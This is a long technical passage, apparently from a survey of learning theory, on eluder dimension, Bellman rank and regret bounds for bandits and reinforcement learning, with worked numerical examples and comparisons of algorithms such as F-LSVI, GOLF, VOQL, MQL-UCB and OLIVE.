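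### Generalised linear models

A generalised linear model applies a fixed increasing function σ, called the link or activation, to a linear function, so f(x) = σ(⟨θ, x⟩). The logistic model uses the sigmoid σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), which turns any real number into a probability.

If the slope of σ always lies between μ and L, two functions differ by μ to L times the difference between their linear parts. A combined disagreement of ε on earlier actions therefore allows a linear disagreement of up to ε/μ, while a surprise at x requires a linear disagreement of only ε/L. In the determinant argument, each surprise guarantees only xᵀV⁻¹x > μ²/(2L²), so there can be about (L/μ)² times as many surprises. Li and colleagues say it is an open question whether this factor is needed.

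The factor (L/μ)² can be very large. If the linear part ranges from −5 to 5, the sigmoid's slope varies from 0.25 at the centre to 0.0066 at the ends, so the factor is about 1,400. For a range of −10 to 10, it is about 30 million.

For a given activation, Li and colleagues define the generalised rank of a class as the smallest number of features with which a generalised linear model can represent every function in it. When the slope of the activation is bounded away from zero, the eluder dimension is at most this rank, up to the factors above. They ask whether a small eluder dimension also implies a small rank, which would mean that generalised linear classes are, in effect, the only ones with a small eluder dimension.

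A small eluder dimension does not imply a small generalized linear rank, as parity functions show. Each parity function takes a list of d bits and reports whether the number of ones among a chosen subset of the bits is even or odd. Parities are linear in arithmetic modulo 2, so the earlier values leave a new input's value undetermined only if that input is linearly independent of the earlier ones. At most d inputs can be linearly independent. But a generalized linear model needs at least 2^(d/2) − 1 features to represent the class, whichever increasing activation it uses. For d = 40, the eluder dimension is 40 and the rank is more than a million.

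For two-valued functions, the gap cannot be much larger than this. Li and colleagues conjectured that some classes have a constant eluder dimension but need arbitrarily many features, even if only the sign of the linear function has to be right. Hanneke's lower bound rules this out, because a two-valued class of eluder dimension d has at most 2ᵈ functions, and one feature per function is always enough. *Sign-Rank, Index, and List Replicability* (Blondal, Hatami and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result, bounding the number of features by a doubly exponential function of the star number alone. The bound also covers classes with an infinite eluder dimension, such as thresholds.

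### A single ReLU unit

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) activation, max(u, 0), has zero slope for negative inputs, so the bound for generalised linear models doesn't apply. Li and colleagues prove that the eluder dimension of ReLU models can be exponentially larger than the number of features, a result that Dong, Yang and Ma obtained independently.

The construction builds an indicator class out of ReLU units. Choose a set U of unit vectors such that ⟨u, v⟩ ≤ 1 − h for every two of them, and for each u in U define

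f_u(x) = max( ⟨u, x⟩ − (1 − h), 0 ).

This function equals h at u and 0 at every other vector in U. It is a small bump on the part of the sphere nearest to u and flat everywhere else. The class also contains the zero function, which differs from the bump by h at u and agrees with it on the rest of U. So at any tolerance below h, every vector in U is surprising, whatever the order.

The remaining question is how many vectors U can contain. In high dimensions, the sphere has room for a very large number of directions that are well separated from each other. A cap around u that contains all unit vectors with ⟨u, x⟩ > 1 − h covers at most a fraction ½(2h − h²)^((d−1)/2) of the sphere, so U can have at least 2(2h − h²)^(−(d−1)/2) members. With 20 inputs and h = 0.1, that is about 14 million, whereas a linear class of the same size has a dimension of at most about 500. The bumps need not be small,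 either. With 100 inputs and h = 0.5, there is room for about 3 million. (Li and colleagues state the exponent as d/2, which comes from a packing bound for the solid ball. On its surface the exponent is (d − 1)/2, and the growth is still exponential.)

Any class of neural networks that can reproduce these single units has an eluder dimension at least as large. Regret bounds based on the eluder dimension are therefore too large to be useful for ReLU networks with more than a few inputs, although other algorithms can learn some ReLU classes.

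The flat part of the activation causes the problem. The leaky ReLU, which has a slope of 0.01 instead of 0 for negative inputs, satisfies the bound for generalised linear models with a factor of 10,000. This constant is large, but the bound grows only in proportion to d. With the leak, the learner gets a little information about the bump's position from each failed trial, whereas with an ordinary ReLU it learns only that the bump is elsewhere.

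### Logistic models and small costs

The sigmoid's slope is never zero, but it can come close, which matters most when the best action rarely fails. Suppose each action has a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a machine fault and 0 otherwise, and the learner wants to minimise the total loss. Let η⋆ be the mean loss of the best action. The variance of such a loss is at most its mean, so a small η⋆ also means little noise, and regret should scale with √(η⋆T) instead of √T. With a million rounds and a fault rate of 0.001 for the best action, √(η⋆T) is about 32 and √T is 1,000.

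In a logistic model with parameters of length at most S, the mean cost can be as low as about e⁻ˢ, which is 0.001 for S ≈ 7. The slope of the sigmoid at that point is also about e⁻ˢ. So models that allow a very small cost also have a large ratio between the steepest and flattest slopes. If the eluder dimension grew in proportion to eˢ, it would cancel the benefit of the small cost, because the leading term of the regret bound contains the product of the two.

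In *Eluder dimension*, Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues prove that exponential growth does occur. They work with the class of expected excess losses. The excess loss of a candidate f at an action is its expected loss there minus that of the true function. Their dimension is the absolute-value version from the previous section. For the logistic model with log loss, d ≥ 2 features, S ≥ 4 and any tolerance of at most 1/8, they show that for some sets of actions and parameters

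dimension ≥ ( (d − 1)/(4b) ) · exp( b/4300 ), where b is the smaller of d − 1 and S rounded down.

Because of the constant 4300, this result is informative only in the limit. With S = 100 and d = 101, the right-hand side is about 0.26, which is no restriction. It exceeds d − 1 only when b is above about 52,700, where e⁻ˢ is far too small to describe any real cost. The result does show that, in general, any analysis whose leading term contains this global dimension has an exponential dependence on S. It does not determine how large the dimension is at realistic values such as S = 7.

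### The localised eluder dimension

Bakhtiari and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting which tolerances count. An action is surprising at tolerance ω if some candidate has a total excess loss of at most ω on the earlier actions but more than ω on the new one. The global dimension at ε allows every tolerance ω ≥ ε, while the localised dimension, dim^σ(ε), allows only those between ε and σ.

For the logistic model with σ about e⁻ˢ/12, the localised dimension is at most of order d log(1 + S²/ε), with no exponential factor. This is because we can always choose a witness whose excess loss at the new action is only just above ω. If the excess loss is larger, moving the witness's parameters part of the way towards the true ones reduces it to this level without increasing the loss on earlier actions. When ω is at most σ, the linear parts of this witness and the true model differ by less than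 about 1 at the new and earlier actions. The slope of the sigmoid changes by only a constant factor over that distance, so the class behaves like a linear one.

The optimistic algorithm of Bakhtiari and colleagues does not use σ, which appears only in the analysis. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret satisfies, for every σ between 1/T and the largest possible excess loss,

Reg(T) ≤ 3√(η⋆TΓ) + 6Γ + (4β/σ + 1) · dim^σ(σ) + 1,

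where Γ is of order dim^σ(1/T) · β log T. The third term bounds the number of rounds with an excess loss above σ, by the same counting argument as in the previous section. These are the rounds in which the learner still follows a candidate far from the truth, and each costs at most 1.

The exponential factor appears only in this third term, through 1/σ. For the logistic model, β is of order Sd log(ST). Up to logarithms, the leading term is therefore d√(Sη⋆T), and the third term is of order d²S²eˢ, which hardly grows with T. The leading term nearly matches a lower bound of order d√(η⋆(1 − η⋆)T) that Abeille and colleagues proved in 2021.

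The additive term is still large. If η⋆ is about e⁻ˢ, the leading term exceeds it only after roughly d²S³e³ˢ rounds, which is more than 10¹³ for d = 10 and S = 7. Faury and colleagues had already obtained a bound of this type in 2022, using an initial phase of deliberate exploration. Moving this phase from the algorithm into the analysis is useful for MDPs, where the learner cannot simply choose which states to explore.

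### Regret when rewards have little noise

A problem can have little noise because its costs are small. A more general measure of noise is Λ, the sum of the reward variances over all T rounds, which can be far smaller than T. *How Does Variance Shape the Regret in Contextual Bandits?* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) studies whether regret in contextual bandits can scale with √Λ instead of √T. In a contextual bandit, the learner observes a context, such as a patient's type, before choosing one of A actions.

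An algorithm that Foster and Rakhlin published in 2020 has regret of order √(AT log N) + A log N in this setting, whatever the eluder dimension of the class. Jia and colleagues prove that T cannot simply be replaced by Λ in this bound, although it can be for ordinary bandits. For any A and any d up to √(AT), there is a class of eluder dimension at most d on which every algorithm has regret of order at least √(min(A, d)·Λ) + d. The d term remains even if the rewards have no noise.

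A small version of their construction shows why. Suppose there are 100 types of patient, each arriving 1,000 times, and 11 treatments. The standard treatment always gives a reward of 1/2. The other ten give 0, except that at most one combination of type and treatment gives 1. There are 1,000 such combinations, so the class has 1,001 functions and an eluder dimension of 1,000.

A learner that tries every combination once loses about 500 units of reward if none of them works. A learner that never tries the one that works also loses 500, or 1/2 on each of 1,000 patients. A learner that tries a fraction p of the combinations loses 500p if none works and, on average, at least 500(1 − p) if one does. So for some function in the class it loses at least 250. If T were replaced by Λ = 0, the bound would be only about 11 × log 1,001, or 76, up to constants.

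The best possible rate also depends on whether an adversary can set the variance of a reward after seeing the learner's action. The table gives the bounds for A ≤ d ≤ √(AT), omitting log T factors.

| Variance in each round | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed before the action and known to the learner | √(AΛ log N) + d log N | √(AΛ) + d |
| Chosen after the action | d√(Λ log N) + d log N | √(dΛ) + d |

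Pacchiano (2024), in *Second Order Bounds for Contextual Bandits with Function Approximation*, independently obtained the upper bound in the second row by extending Russo and Van Roy's optimistic least-squares algorithm. When the noise level is known in advance, Pacchiano's bound is √(dΛ log N) + d log N, which improves on Jia and colleagues' bound when the dimension is smaller than the number of actions. There is still a gap of √d between the upper and lower bounds in the second row.

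Regret still depends on the eluder dimension d when each candidate predicts the whole distribution of rewards and not just the mean. Wang and colleagues showed in 2024 that regret is then of order √(dΛ log N) + d log N, where Λ is the variance of the rewards the learner receives. Jia and colleagues proved that this dependence on d is unavoidable in general, even when there are fewer actions than d.

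Low-noise regret must therefore depend on the eluder dimension in the worst case, though not for every class. This dependence is usually hard to see because averaging out the noise adds more regret. With ordinary noise, Λ is proportional to T, and the d term is no larger than √(AT) whenever d ≤ √(AT). Once d exceeds √(AT), low noise no longer improves the worst-case rate. In the example with patients, a learner facing many more types would do better to give everyone the standard treatment.

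## Eluder-dimension bounds for Markov decision processes

In a bandit, every reward is a noisy measurement of the function the learner wants to know. An MDP offers no such measurement of Q⋆(s, a), because Q⋆ includes the reward from acting optimally for the rest of the episode, which the learner does not yet know how to do. A model-based algorithm avoids this problem by learning the transitions, which it can observe, and computing values from them. A value-based algorithm learns Q-functions directly and replaces the missing future reward with its own estimate for the next step. The analysis of both reduces to a sum of confidence-set widths, but the value-based approach needs much stronger assumptions about the function class.

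### Posterior sampling over models

*Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) extends the bandit argument to MDPs with a form of Thompson sampling. Before each episode, the learner draws one MDP from its posterior, computes that MDP's optimal policy, and follows it for the whole episode. States are vectors, and the next state is a mean p(s, a) plus random noise. The learner starts with one class of candidates for p and another for the expected reward.

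As in a bandit, the sampled MDP and the true one have the same distribution given the data, so expected regret equals the expected gap between what the sampled MDP predicts for its policy and what that policy earns. This gap is a sum of Bellman errors over the states visited. Each Bellman error combines the error in the reward with the effect of an error in p on future value. Bounding the second part requires a new assumption, that if two next-state distributions have means a distance x apart, their expected future values differ by at most Kx. Regret is then at most the sum of the reward widths plus K times the sum of the transition widths.

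The count of wide rounds needs one change. The learner does not update its confidence sets until the episode ends, so the same surprise can recur at every step of an episode. The number of wide steps is at most (4β/ε² + H)·d instead of (4β/ε² + 1)·d, and the extra H affects only a term that hardly grows with T. Up to logarithms, expected regret over T episodes is of order

σ_R √(k_R d_R HT) + K σ_P √(k_P d_P HT).

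The subscripts R and P stand for rewards and transitions, σ is the noise level, d is the eluder dimension and K is an average over the prior. The Kolmogorov dimension k is the rate at which the logarithm of the covering number N(F, α) grows relative to log(1/α), so it plays the same role here as log N does in the bandit bound.

The constant K can be large. Suppose a robot earns 1 if it stops to the left of a ledge and 0 if it goes over. If its position has normal noise with standard deviation σ, shifting the mean by x changes the expected reward by at most 0.4x/σ, so K is 0.4/σ. In the leading term K multiplies σ, so the dependence on σ cancels, but K also multiplies the lower-order terms, which grow like 1/σ as σ shrinks. In a tabular MDP, where each state is represented by a vector with a single 1, K can be as large as √S/2. The leading term is then of order S²A√(HT), whereas the best tabular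 bounds have √(SA) in place of S²A.

### Fitting only the values

A full transition model contains much that has no bearing on reward, so Ayoub, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression*, judge a candidate model only by how well it predicts values. Before each episode, their algorithm picks the most optimistic model in its confidence set, computes that model's optimal value functions, and follows the corresponding policy. After each transition from (s, a) to s′, it stores y = V(s′), where V is the current value function for the next step. A candidate model's prediction of y is the average of V over the model's next-state distribution, and the algorithm scores the model by the squared difference between the two. It uses these scores to define the confidence set in the usual way.

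Suppose an action leads to states X, Y and Z, whose values under V are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. A model with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and a model with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 both predict an average value of 0.46. The algorithm does not distinguish the two models, and does not need to as long as these values stay the same. The chosen model's Bellman error is its predicted average of V minus the true average, and the regression controls this difference.

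The bandit theory now applies with the triple (s, a, V) as the decision and one function per candidate model. If each reward is at most 1/H and the transitions are the same at every step, regret is of order √(d log N · HT), where d and N belong to this class of functions. In a linear mixture model, the true transition probabilities are a weighted sum of d known models with unknown weights. Regret is then of order d√(HT), and Ayoub and colleagues prove a lower bound of order √(dT). (Their abstract counts steps instead of episodes, and its rate is √H larger than their theorem implies.)

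The value functions change from episode to episode, but this causes no statistical difficulty. The algorithm fixes V before the episode starts, so the noise in y has mean zero, and each stored y is still computed with the value function that was current when the learner recorded it. Realisability of the model class is therefore a sufficient assumption.

RiverSwim is a chain of three to five states where the learner has to swim against a current to reach the large reward. In simulations on it, value-targeted regression with optimism learned faster than the competing algorithms, which could barely learn a good policy in 100,000 episodes. When the learner explored with occasional random actions instead of optimism, fitting value targets did worse than estimating next-state frequencies.

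### Likelihood sets for hidden states

In a partially observable problem, the learner sees only observations that depend on a hidden state, as when a doctor sees symptoms but not the disease. Liu and colleagues' optimistic maximum-likelihood algorithm (2022) applies the log-likelihood confidence set to whole sequences of observations. The algorithm works when the observations contain enough information to distinguish the hidden states.

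For each remaining model, the likelihood condition bounds a sum over past episodes by a quantity of order β. Each term is the square of the model's average absolute error over the histories that the episode's policy produces. The squared eluder dimension over histories would need the average of the squared errors, which can be much larger. For example, an error of 1 on 1% of histories has a squared average of 0.0001 but an average square of 0.01. Liu and colleagues therefore use absolute errors, whose averages add up. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total absolute error on past episodes is at most about √(βT), and the counting argument allows about (√(βT)/ε + 1)·d episodes with an error above ε. Summing gives regret of order d√(βT), up to a logarithm, where squared errors would give √(dβT).

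*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) treats the whole policy as a single decision, so the squared average is the right quantity and the squared dimension applies directly. An opponent reacts to the learner's last m policies, so regret compares the learner with the best fixed policy and the opponent's response to it. If each reward is at most 1/H, regret is of order √(HβdT) + m log T, where d is the dimension of a class of functions of policies. A lower bound shows that the √(dT) part is unavoidable.

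### A target that moves

*Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (Wang, Salakhutdinov and Yang, 2020) takes a value-based approach. Before each episode, its algorithm, F-LSVI, works backwards from the last step, as UCB-VI does in tabular problems. At step h it does the following.

1. It labels every past transition from (s, a) to s′ with the reward plus the largest value of its current estimate Qₕ₊₁ at s′.
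2. It finds the function fₕ in F with the smallest squared error on these labels.
3. It forms a confidence set around fₕ and uses the width of the set at (s, a) as a bonus bₕ(s, a).
4. It sets Qₕ = fₕ + bₕ, capped at the largest possible value.

The learner then plays the greedy policy of these estimates. The average label at (s, a) is (Bₕ Qₕ₊₁)(s, a). If the confidence set contains Bₕ Qₕ₊₁ at every step, Qₕ is at least Bₕ Qₕ₊₁ everywhere, and by induction Qₕ is at least Q⋆ₕ. Regret is then at most about twice the sum of the bonuses along the path, which can be bounded using the eluder dimension.

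This induction can break because Bₕ Qₕ₊₁ may not be in F. Suppose the first step has two actions, each with a Q⋆ value of 0.5, and that for this step F contains only Q⋆ and a function that predicts 0.9 and 0.1. The estimate for the second step is still too optimistic, so the average labels are 0.9 and 0.5, and neither function matches both. If the learner has tried only the first action, the second function fits perfectly and the confidence set soon excludes Q⋆. The learner then values the second action at 0.1, below its true value of 0.5, so optimism fails.

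Wang and colleagues assume a strong form of completeness. For every function V from states to the allowed range of values, F must contain the expected reward plus the expected next value under V. They need this because the bonuses can give Qₕ₊₁ almost any shape. If transitions are deterministic, F must contain the reward plus any such function of the next state, so its eluder dimension is at least the number of different next states. Jin and colleagues' GOLF needs completeness only for functions in F, because it is optimistic only at the first state and uses no bonuses.

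The other difficulty is that the labels depend on the data. Value-targeted regression keeps old labels fixed, but F-LSVI relabels all past transitions with the newest Qₕ₊₁, which it computed from the same episodes. If a state looked good by chance, the label of every transition into that state is too high, and the noise no longer has mean zero. The remedy, as for UCB-VI, is a union bound over all the functions Qₕ₊₁ that could have arisen. For F-LSVI, this requires covers of F and of the possible bonus functions, and the logarithms of both covering numbers enter the radius β.

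A bonus depends on the whole dataset, so the logarithm of the second covering number could grow in proportion to T, which would make the regret bound useless. Wang and colleagues avoid this by computing the bonus from a small sample of the data. They define a data point's sensitivity as the largest share it can have in the total squared disagreement between two functions in F, leaving out pairs that hardly disagree. They keep each point with probability proportional to its sensitivity and give the kept points more weight to compensate.

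For unrelated actions, a data point has sensitivity 1/n if the learner has played its action n times, so the sensitivities add up to the number of actions tried. A single trial of a rare action has sensitivity 1 and always stays, whereas uniform sampling would usually lose it. For a general class, the sum is at most of order d, the eluder dimension, up to logarithms. The sample therefore has about d log N different points. Describing each one takes log N_SA, where N_SA is the covering number of the state-action pairs, so β is of order d log N · log N_SA. With step-dependent transitions and total reward at most 1, the regret is of order

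d √(log N · log N_SA) · H√T.

For a linear MDP, all three complexity factors are of order d, which gives a regret bound of d²H√T. The bound for LSVI-UCB, an earlier algorithm for linear MDPs, has d^(3/2) instead of d² because the algorithm's bonus depends on the data only through a d × d matrix.

### Weighted regression

*VOQL* (Agarwal, Jin and Zhang, 2022) removes both the bonus functions' contribution and a factor of √H from the leading term. Its algorithm divides each squared error by an estimate σ² of the label's variance, so precise labels count for more. For a new point z, let D² be the largest ratio, over pairs of functions f and g, of (f(z) − g(z))² to the weighted sum of their squared differences on earlier data plus a constant λ. The generalised eluder dimension d is the largest total of min(1, D²/σ²) over any T points and any allowed weights. For linear functions, D² is essentially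 the quantity xᵀV⁻¹x from the elliptical potential lemma.

The bonus at a point is about √β · D. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the bonuses over all HT steps add up to about

√( Σσ² ) · √( β Σ D²/σ² ) ≤ √T · √(βHd).

The first factor is √T because the variances within an episode add up to about 1 on average, as in the tabular case. Without the weights, it would be √(HT). The second sum is at most d for each of the H steps.

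The radius β is only of order log N, by the same argument that keeps an extra √S out of UCB-VI's leading term. Only the difference between the estimated next-step value and V⋆ needs a union bound over bonuses. The variance of this difference shrinks as data accumulate, so the bonus functions affect only terms that hardly grow with T. The regret is therefore of order √(dHT log N).

The weights on old data must stay valid as the estimates change, and a similar 2022 proof by Hu and colleagues failed at this step. Agarwal and colleagues maintain two further estimates, one deliberately too high and one too low, and the gap between them bounds the variance of the remainder.

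They also state that, when all weights are 1, the generalised dimension exceeds the ordinary one by at most 1, which is not quite right. With a single arm played 10,000 times and λ = 1, the total is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10,000, or about 9.8, while the eluder dimension is 1. The two dimensions can differ by logarithmic factors, as Li and Zhang (2026) note in *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation*.

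Zhao, He and Gu (2023), in *A Nearly Optimal and Low-Switching Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, obtain the same leading term with a simpler policy. VOQL's choice of action can depend on what happened earlier in the episode, while their algorithm, MQL-UCB, acts greedily on a single Q-function. It changes this function only when the data since the last change have added enough to the total of D²/σ². This rule generalises waiting for a determinant to double, and it allows at most about dH changes. Rare changes also keep the set of possible value functions small. In the leading term of the regret bound, T can be replaced by the sum of the variances of next-step values along the paths played, so the bound adapts to randomness. Like VOQL, MQL-UCB needs F to contain both the average of the labels and the average of their squares.

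The table compares these algorithms, leaving out constants, logarithms and lower-order terms. The last column is for a linear MDP with d = 10, H = 20 and a million episodes.

| Algorithm | General class | Linear MDP | Policy changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-LSVI | d √(log N · log N_SA) · H√T | d²H√T | T | 2,000,000 |
| GOLF | √(d log N) · H√T | dH√T | T | 200,000 |
| VOQL | √(dHT log N) | d√(HT) | d²H | 45,000 |
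| MQL-UCB | √(dHT log N) | d√(HT) | dH | 45,000 |

In the example, the lower-order term is d⁶H⁵, or 3.2 trillion, for VOQL and H^(5/2) d⁵ √(H + d²), or about 2 billion, for MQL-UCB, so neither guarantee is informative at a million episodes. For large T, however, the rate d√(HT) matches the lower bound for linear MDPs up to logarithms.

Even a good initial guess at Q⋆ does not improve the worst case. Li and Zhang prove that a learner given a Q-function within ζ of Q⋆ everywhere can still need about Hd²/ε² episodes to bring average regret down to ε, when ε is small compared with ζ. The guess settles only differences larger than ζ, so the learner still has to resolve the smaller ones. A guess helps if, at each state and action, it is either exactly right or wrong by at least a fixed margin, because the learner can then detect where to relearn.

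### Realisability without completeness

Completeness is a strong assumption, but realisability alone does not guarantee efficient learning. Du and colleagues proved in 2019 that a learner may need about 2ᴴ episodes even if a linear function approximates Q⋆ with a small error. For example, if one of the 2ᴴ leaves of a binary tree gives a reward of 1 and the others give none, Q⋆ is 1 along the path to that leaf and 0 elsewhere. Each state-action pair has a feature vector of length 1, and the inner products between different pairs are at most 0.1 in absolute value. Setting the parameter vector θ at each step to the feature vector of the correct pair gives a linear function within 0.1 of Q⋆ everywhere. For H = 100, random vectors with about 28,000 features are enough, but the learner still has to search 2¹⁰⁰ leaves.

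A bandit learner with 2¹⁰⁰ arms also fails on this construction, so the difficulty comes from the approximation error rather than the number of steps. Exact linearity removes the difficulty in a bandit but not in an MDP. In a bandit, d trials with linearly independent features and little noise determine θ. For MDPs, Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári proved in 2021 that the learner can need a number of queries exponential in the smaller of d and H, even if Q⋆ is exactly linear in d known features and the learner can query a simulator. Their examples also have exponentially many actions.

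In a bandit, each play of a gives a sample of f⋆(a), whereas trying a in state s of an MDP gives a sample of Q⋆(s, a) only if the learner acts optimally afterwards. Completeness solves this problem by making each step's regression well posed given the estimate for the next step. Deterministic transitions can replace completeness, because one visit reveals the next state exactly and there is no average over next states to fit. For this case, Wen and Van Roy (2013) gave an algorithm that relies only on realisability and acts suboptimally in at most as many episodes as the eluder dimension.

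### Learning without resets

All of these results assume that every episode starts afresh. Osband and Van Roy left learning without resets as an open question. Suppose a learner has to press one of two buttons. One gives a reward of 1 in every later step and the other leads to a state with no reward and no exit, but the learner does not know which is which. A single press shrinks the confidence set to the true model, but half the time the learner can no longer use what it has learned. A learner that presses the wrong button loses at most one episode's reward if there are resets, but all future reward if there are none, so without resets every algorithm's expected regret grows in proportion to time.

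The posterior-sampling argument still works if there are no traps, meaning that in every candidate MDP the best long-run average reward is the same from every state. Let τ be the largest difference that the starting state can make to total future reward in any candidate. A mistake then reduces the learner's total reward by at most about τ.

The learner cuts its single run of n steps into artificial episodes of L steps and draws a new MDP at the start of each. Starting an artificial episode in a bad state adds at most τ to the regret, or τn/L over the whole run. Keeping the same policy for L steps adds a term of order τLd, by the same counting argument that gave the extra H above. With L = √(n/d), both terms are τ√(dn), so regret still grows like √n. For a million steps and d = 10, L is about 316 and the two terms total about 6,300τ. If the learner discounts rewards by a factor γ per step,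 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of n, and average regret per step is of order √(1 − γ), up to a logarithm.

The condition must hold for every candidate, because the learner may act on any of them. A single candidate with a trap makes τ infinite, even if it is false.

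## Bellman rank and learning by elimination

The value-based algorithms of the previous section fit Q-functions by least squares and need completeness. An earlier algorithm, OLIVE, needs realisability but not completeness. It tests each candidate Q-function by its average Bellman error. OLIVE's guarantee depends on the Bellman rank, which is the rank of a matrix of these averages. A lower bound shows that realisability is not enough without a further condition, such as low Bellman rank.

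### One good leaf in a tree

*PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford, 2016) proved the bound, and *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2016) restated it for a tree. The learner starts each episode at the root and picks one of A branches at each of H steps. Only the leaves give rewards. Each leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except for one good leaf, where the probability is 1/2 + ε. The good leaf can be any of the Aᴴ leaves, and the class F contains the optimal Q-function for each possibility. F is therefore realisable, and its log-size is only H log A.

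Trying one leaf reveals nothing about the others, so the problem is a bandit with Aᴴ arms. If no leaf is good, the average leaf gets T/Aᴴ visits in T episodes. Raising one leaf's probability to 1/2 + ε changes what the learner sees only on visits to that leaf. If the learner made v such visits on average before the change, the change makes it at most ε√(2v) more likely to name that leaf as the best. With T = Aᴴ/(72ε²), this increase is at most 1/6 when averaged over leaves. The learner therefore finds the good leaf with probability at most 1/6 + 1/Aᴴ, averaged over its possible positions.

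With A = 4, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, F has about a million functions, so log |F| is about 13.9. A supervised learner would need about 1,400 examples, up to constants. In this reinforcement learning problem, 1.4 million episodes are not enough, and each extra step in the horizon multiplies that number by four.

The original construction by Krishnamurthy and colleagues has only two hidden states per step, one good and one bad. A single wrong action moves the learner to the bad state for the rest of the episode, and the learner observes only the step number. Having few hidden states therefore does not help by itself when Q⋆ depends on the whole history.

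Li's *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* gives a general form of the bound. In the worst case, a learner needs at least order min(Aᴴ, |Π|, SA)/ε² episodes, where Π is the set of policies it chooses from and S is the number of states. Three simple methods each nearly match one of the terms. The learner can take random actions and judge each policy on the episodes whose actions agree with that policy, try every policy about 1/ε² times, or run a tabular algorithm. None is practical when the horizon is long and both the policy class and the state space are large.

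### The average Bellman error

The average Bellman error involves two policies. One policy π collects the data by bringing the learner to step h. From there, the greedy policy of a candidate function f takes over, and f is right on average if its prediction matches the reward plus its own next prediction:

err(f, π, h) = E[ fₕ(sₕ, aₕ) − rₕ − fₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁, aₕ₊₁) ],

where π picks the actions at steps 1 to h − 1, and π_f picks aₕ and aₕ₊₁. (Jin and colleagues also study a variant in which π picks aₕ as well.)

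This error is zero for Q⋆ under every π. When π = π_f, the errors over the H steps sum to the amount by which f overestimates the value of π_f, by the identity from the section on confidence sets.

The errors keep their signs, so they can cancel. Suppose that step 2 has two states, X and Y, and that F contains three functions, f, g and k. Their greedy policies reach X with probabilities 1, 0.25 and 0.5, and otherwise reach Y. The table gives each function's Bellman error in the two states, followed by its average error on the data from each policy.

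| Function judged | Error in X | Error in Y | Data from π_f | Data from π_g | Data from π_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| g | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| k | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |

The function k is wrong in both states, but its own policy visits them equally often, so the errors cancel and its average error on its own data is zero. The data from π_f and π_g show that k is wrong.

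The last three columns form the error matrix. Its final column is one third of the first plus two thirds of the second, because π_k reaches X and Y in the same proportions as that mixture of π_f and π_g. The matrix therefore has rank 2, and it would have rank at most 2 however many functions F contained.

The Bellman rank M is the smallest number for which the error matrix at every step h factorises into vectors with M entries:

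err(f, π_f′, h) = ⟨νₕ(f′), ξₕ(f)⟩ for all f and f′ in F.

The vector νₕ(f′) depends only on the function whose policy collects the data, and ξₕ(f) depends only on the function being tested. The definition also requires a bound ζ on the product of the two vectors' norms, and the results depend on ζ only through its logarithm.

In a tabular problem with S states, the rank is at most S. Let νₕ(f′) list the probabilities with which π_f′ reaches each state at step h, and let ξₕ(f) list the Bellman errors of f in those states when it takes its own greedy action. The average Bellman error is the inner product of these two S-dimensional vectors. The probabilities add up to 1 and each error is at most 2 in absolute value, so ζ = 2√S is enough.

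The tree's Bellman rank is at least A^(H−1) − 1, which is 262,143 for A = 4 and H = 10. To show this, we can pick one function for each node at the last step except the parent of the good leaf. Each function overestimates its own leaf by ε but is correct at the nodes that the other functions' policies reach. The error matrix restricted to these functions is therefore ε times the identity, which has rank A^(H−1) − 1.

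### Problems with a small Bellman rank

The tabular proof works whenever a few numbers summarise how the data-collecting policy affects step h.

*Few hidden states and rich observations.* A robot in a building with 100 rooms sees only camera images, and there are too many possible images to keep a count for each. The data-collecting policy determines how likely the robot is to be in each room at step h. Given the room, the next image, reward and transition depend only on the function under test. The average error is again a sum over rooms of probability times error, so the Bellman rank is at most 100.

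This argument requires every candidate function to depend only on the current observation, so under realisability Q⋆ must do the same. Q⋆ meets this requirement if each image can occur in only one room, but not in the construction with good and bad hidden states, where the observation reveals only the step number.

In *low-rank dynamics*, the current state and action determine the probabilities of M intermediate outcomes, and the outcome alone determines the distribution of the next state. The outcomes correspond to the rooms, so the rank is at most M regardless of the number of states. Jiang and colleagues gave the first sample-efficient algorithm for this case.

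In linear-quadratic control, the state is a vector x of d numbers, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus noise, and the cost is quadratic. If the candidate policies are linear and the candidate value functions are quadratic, every Bellman error is a quadratic function of x. Its average depends on the data-collecting policy only through the averages of the d² products xᵢxⱼ. The constant term adds one more dimension, so the rank is at most d² + 1, or 101 for d = 10. However, OLIVE does not apply directly because it needs a finite number of actions.

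### OLIVE

OLIVE stands for Optimism Led Iterative Value-function Elimination. It starts with all of F and repeats the following steps, ignoring the cost of computation.

1. Among the surviving functions, it picks the f that predicts the highest value at the starting state.
2. It runs π_f for a batch of episodes and estimates err(f, π_f, h) at every step h.
3. If the H estimates add up to at most 5ε/8, it stops and outputs π_f.
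4. Otherwise, it picks a step h where the estimate is at least 5ε/(8H). One must exist.
5. It collects n new episodes, following π_f before step h and taking a random action at step h.
6. It uses these episodes to estimate err(g, π_f, h) for every surviving function g.
7. It eliminates every g whose estimate is larger than φ = ε/(12H√M) in absolute value.

Steps 2 and 3 test whether f correctly predicts the value of its own policy, π_f. With high probability, Q⋆ is never eliminated, because its true average errors are zero and the estimates are accurate to within φ. The optimistic choice therefore predicts at least the optimal value, V⋆. If the errors of f sum to nearly zero, π_f earns almost what f predicts, so it is within ε of optimal. The threshold of 5ε/8 allows for errors in the estimates.

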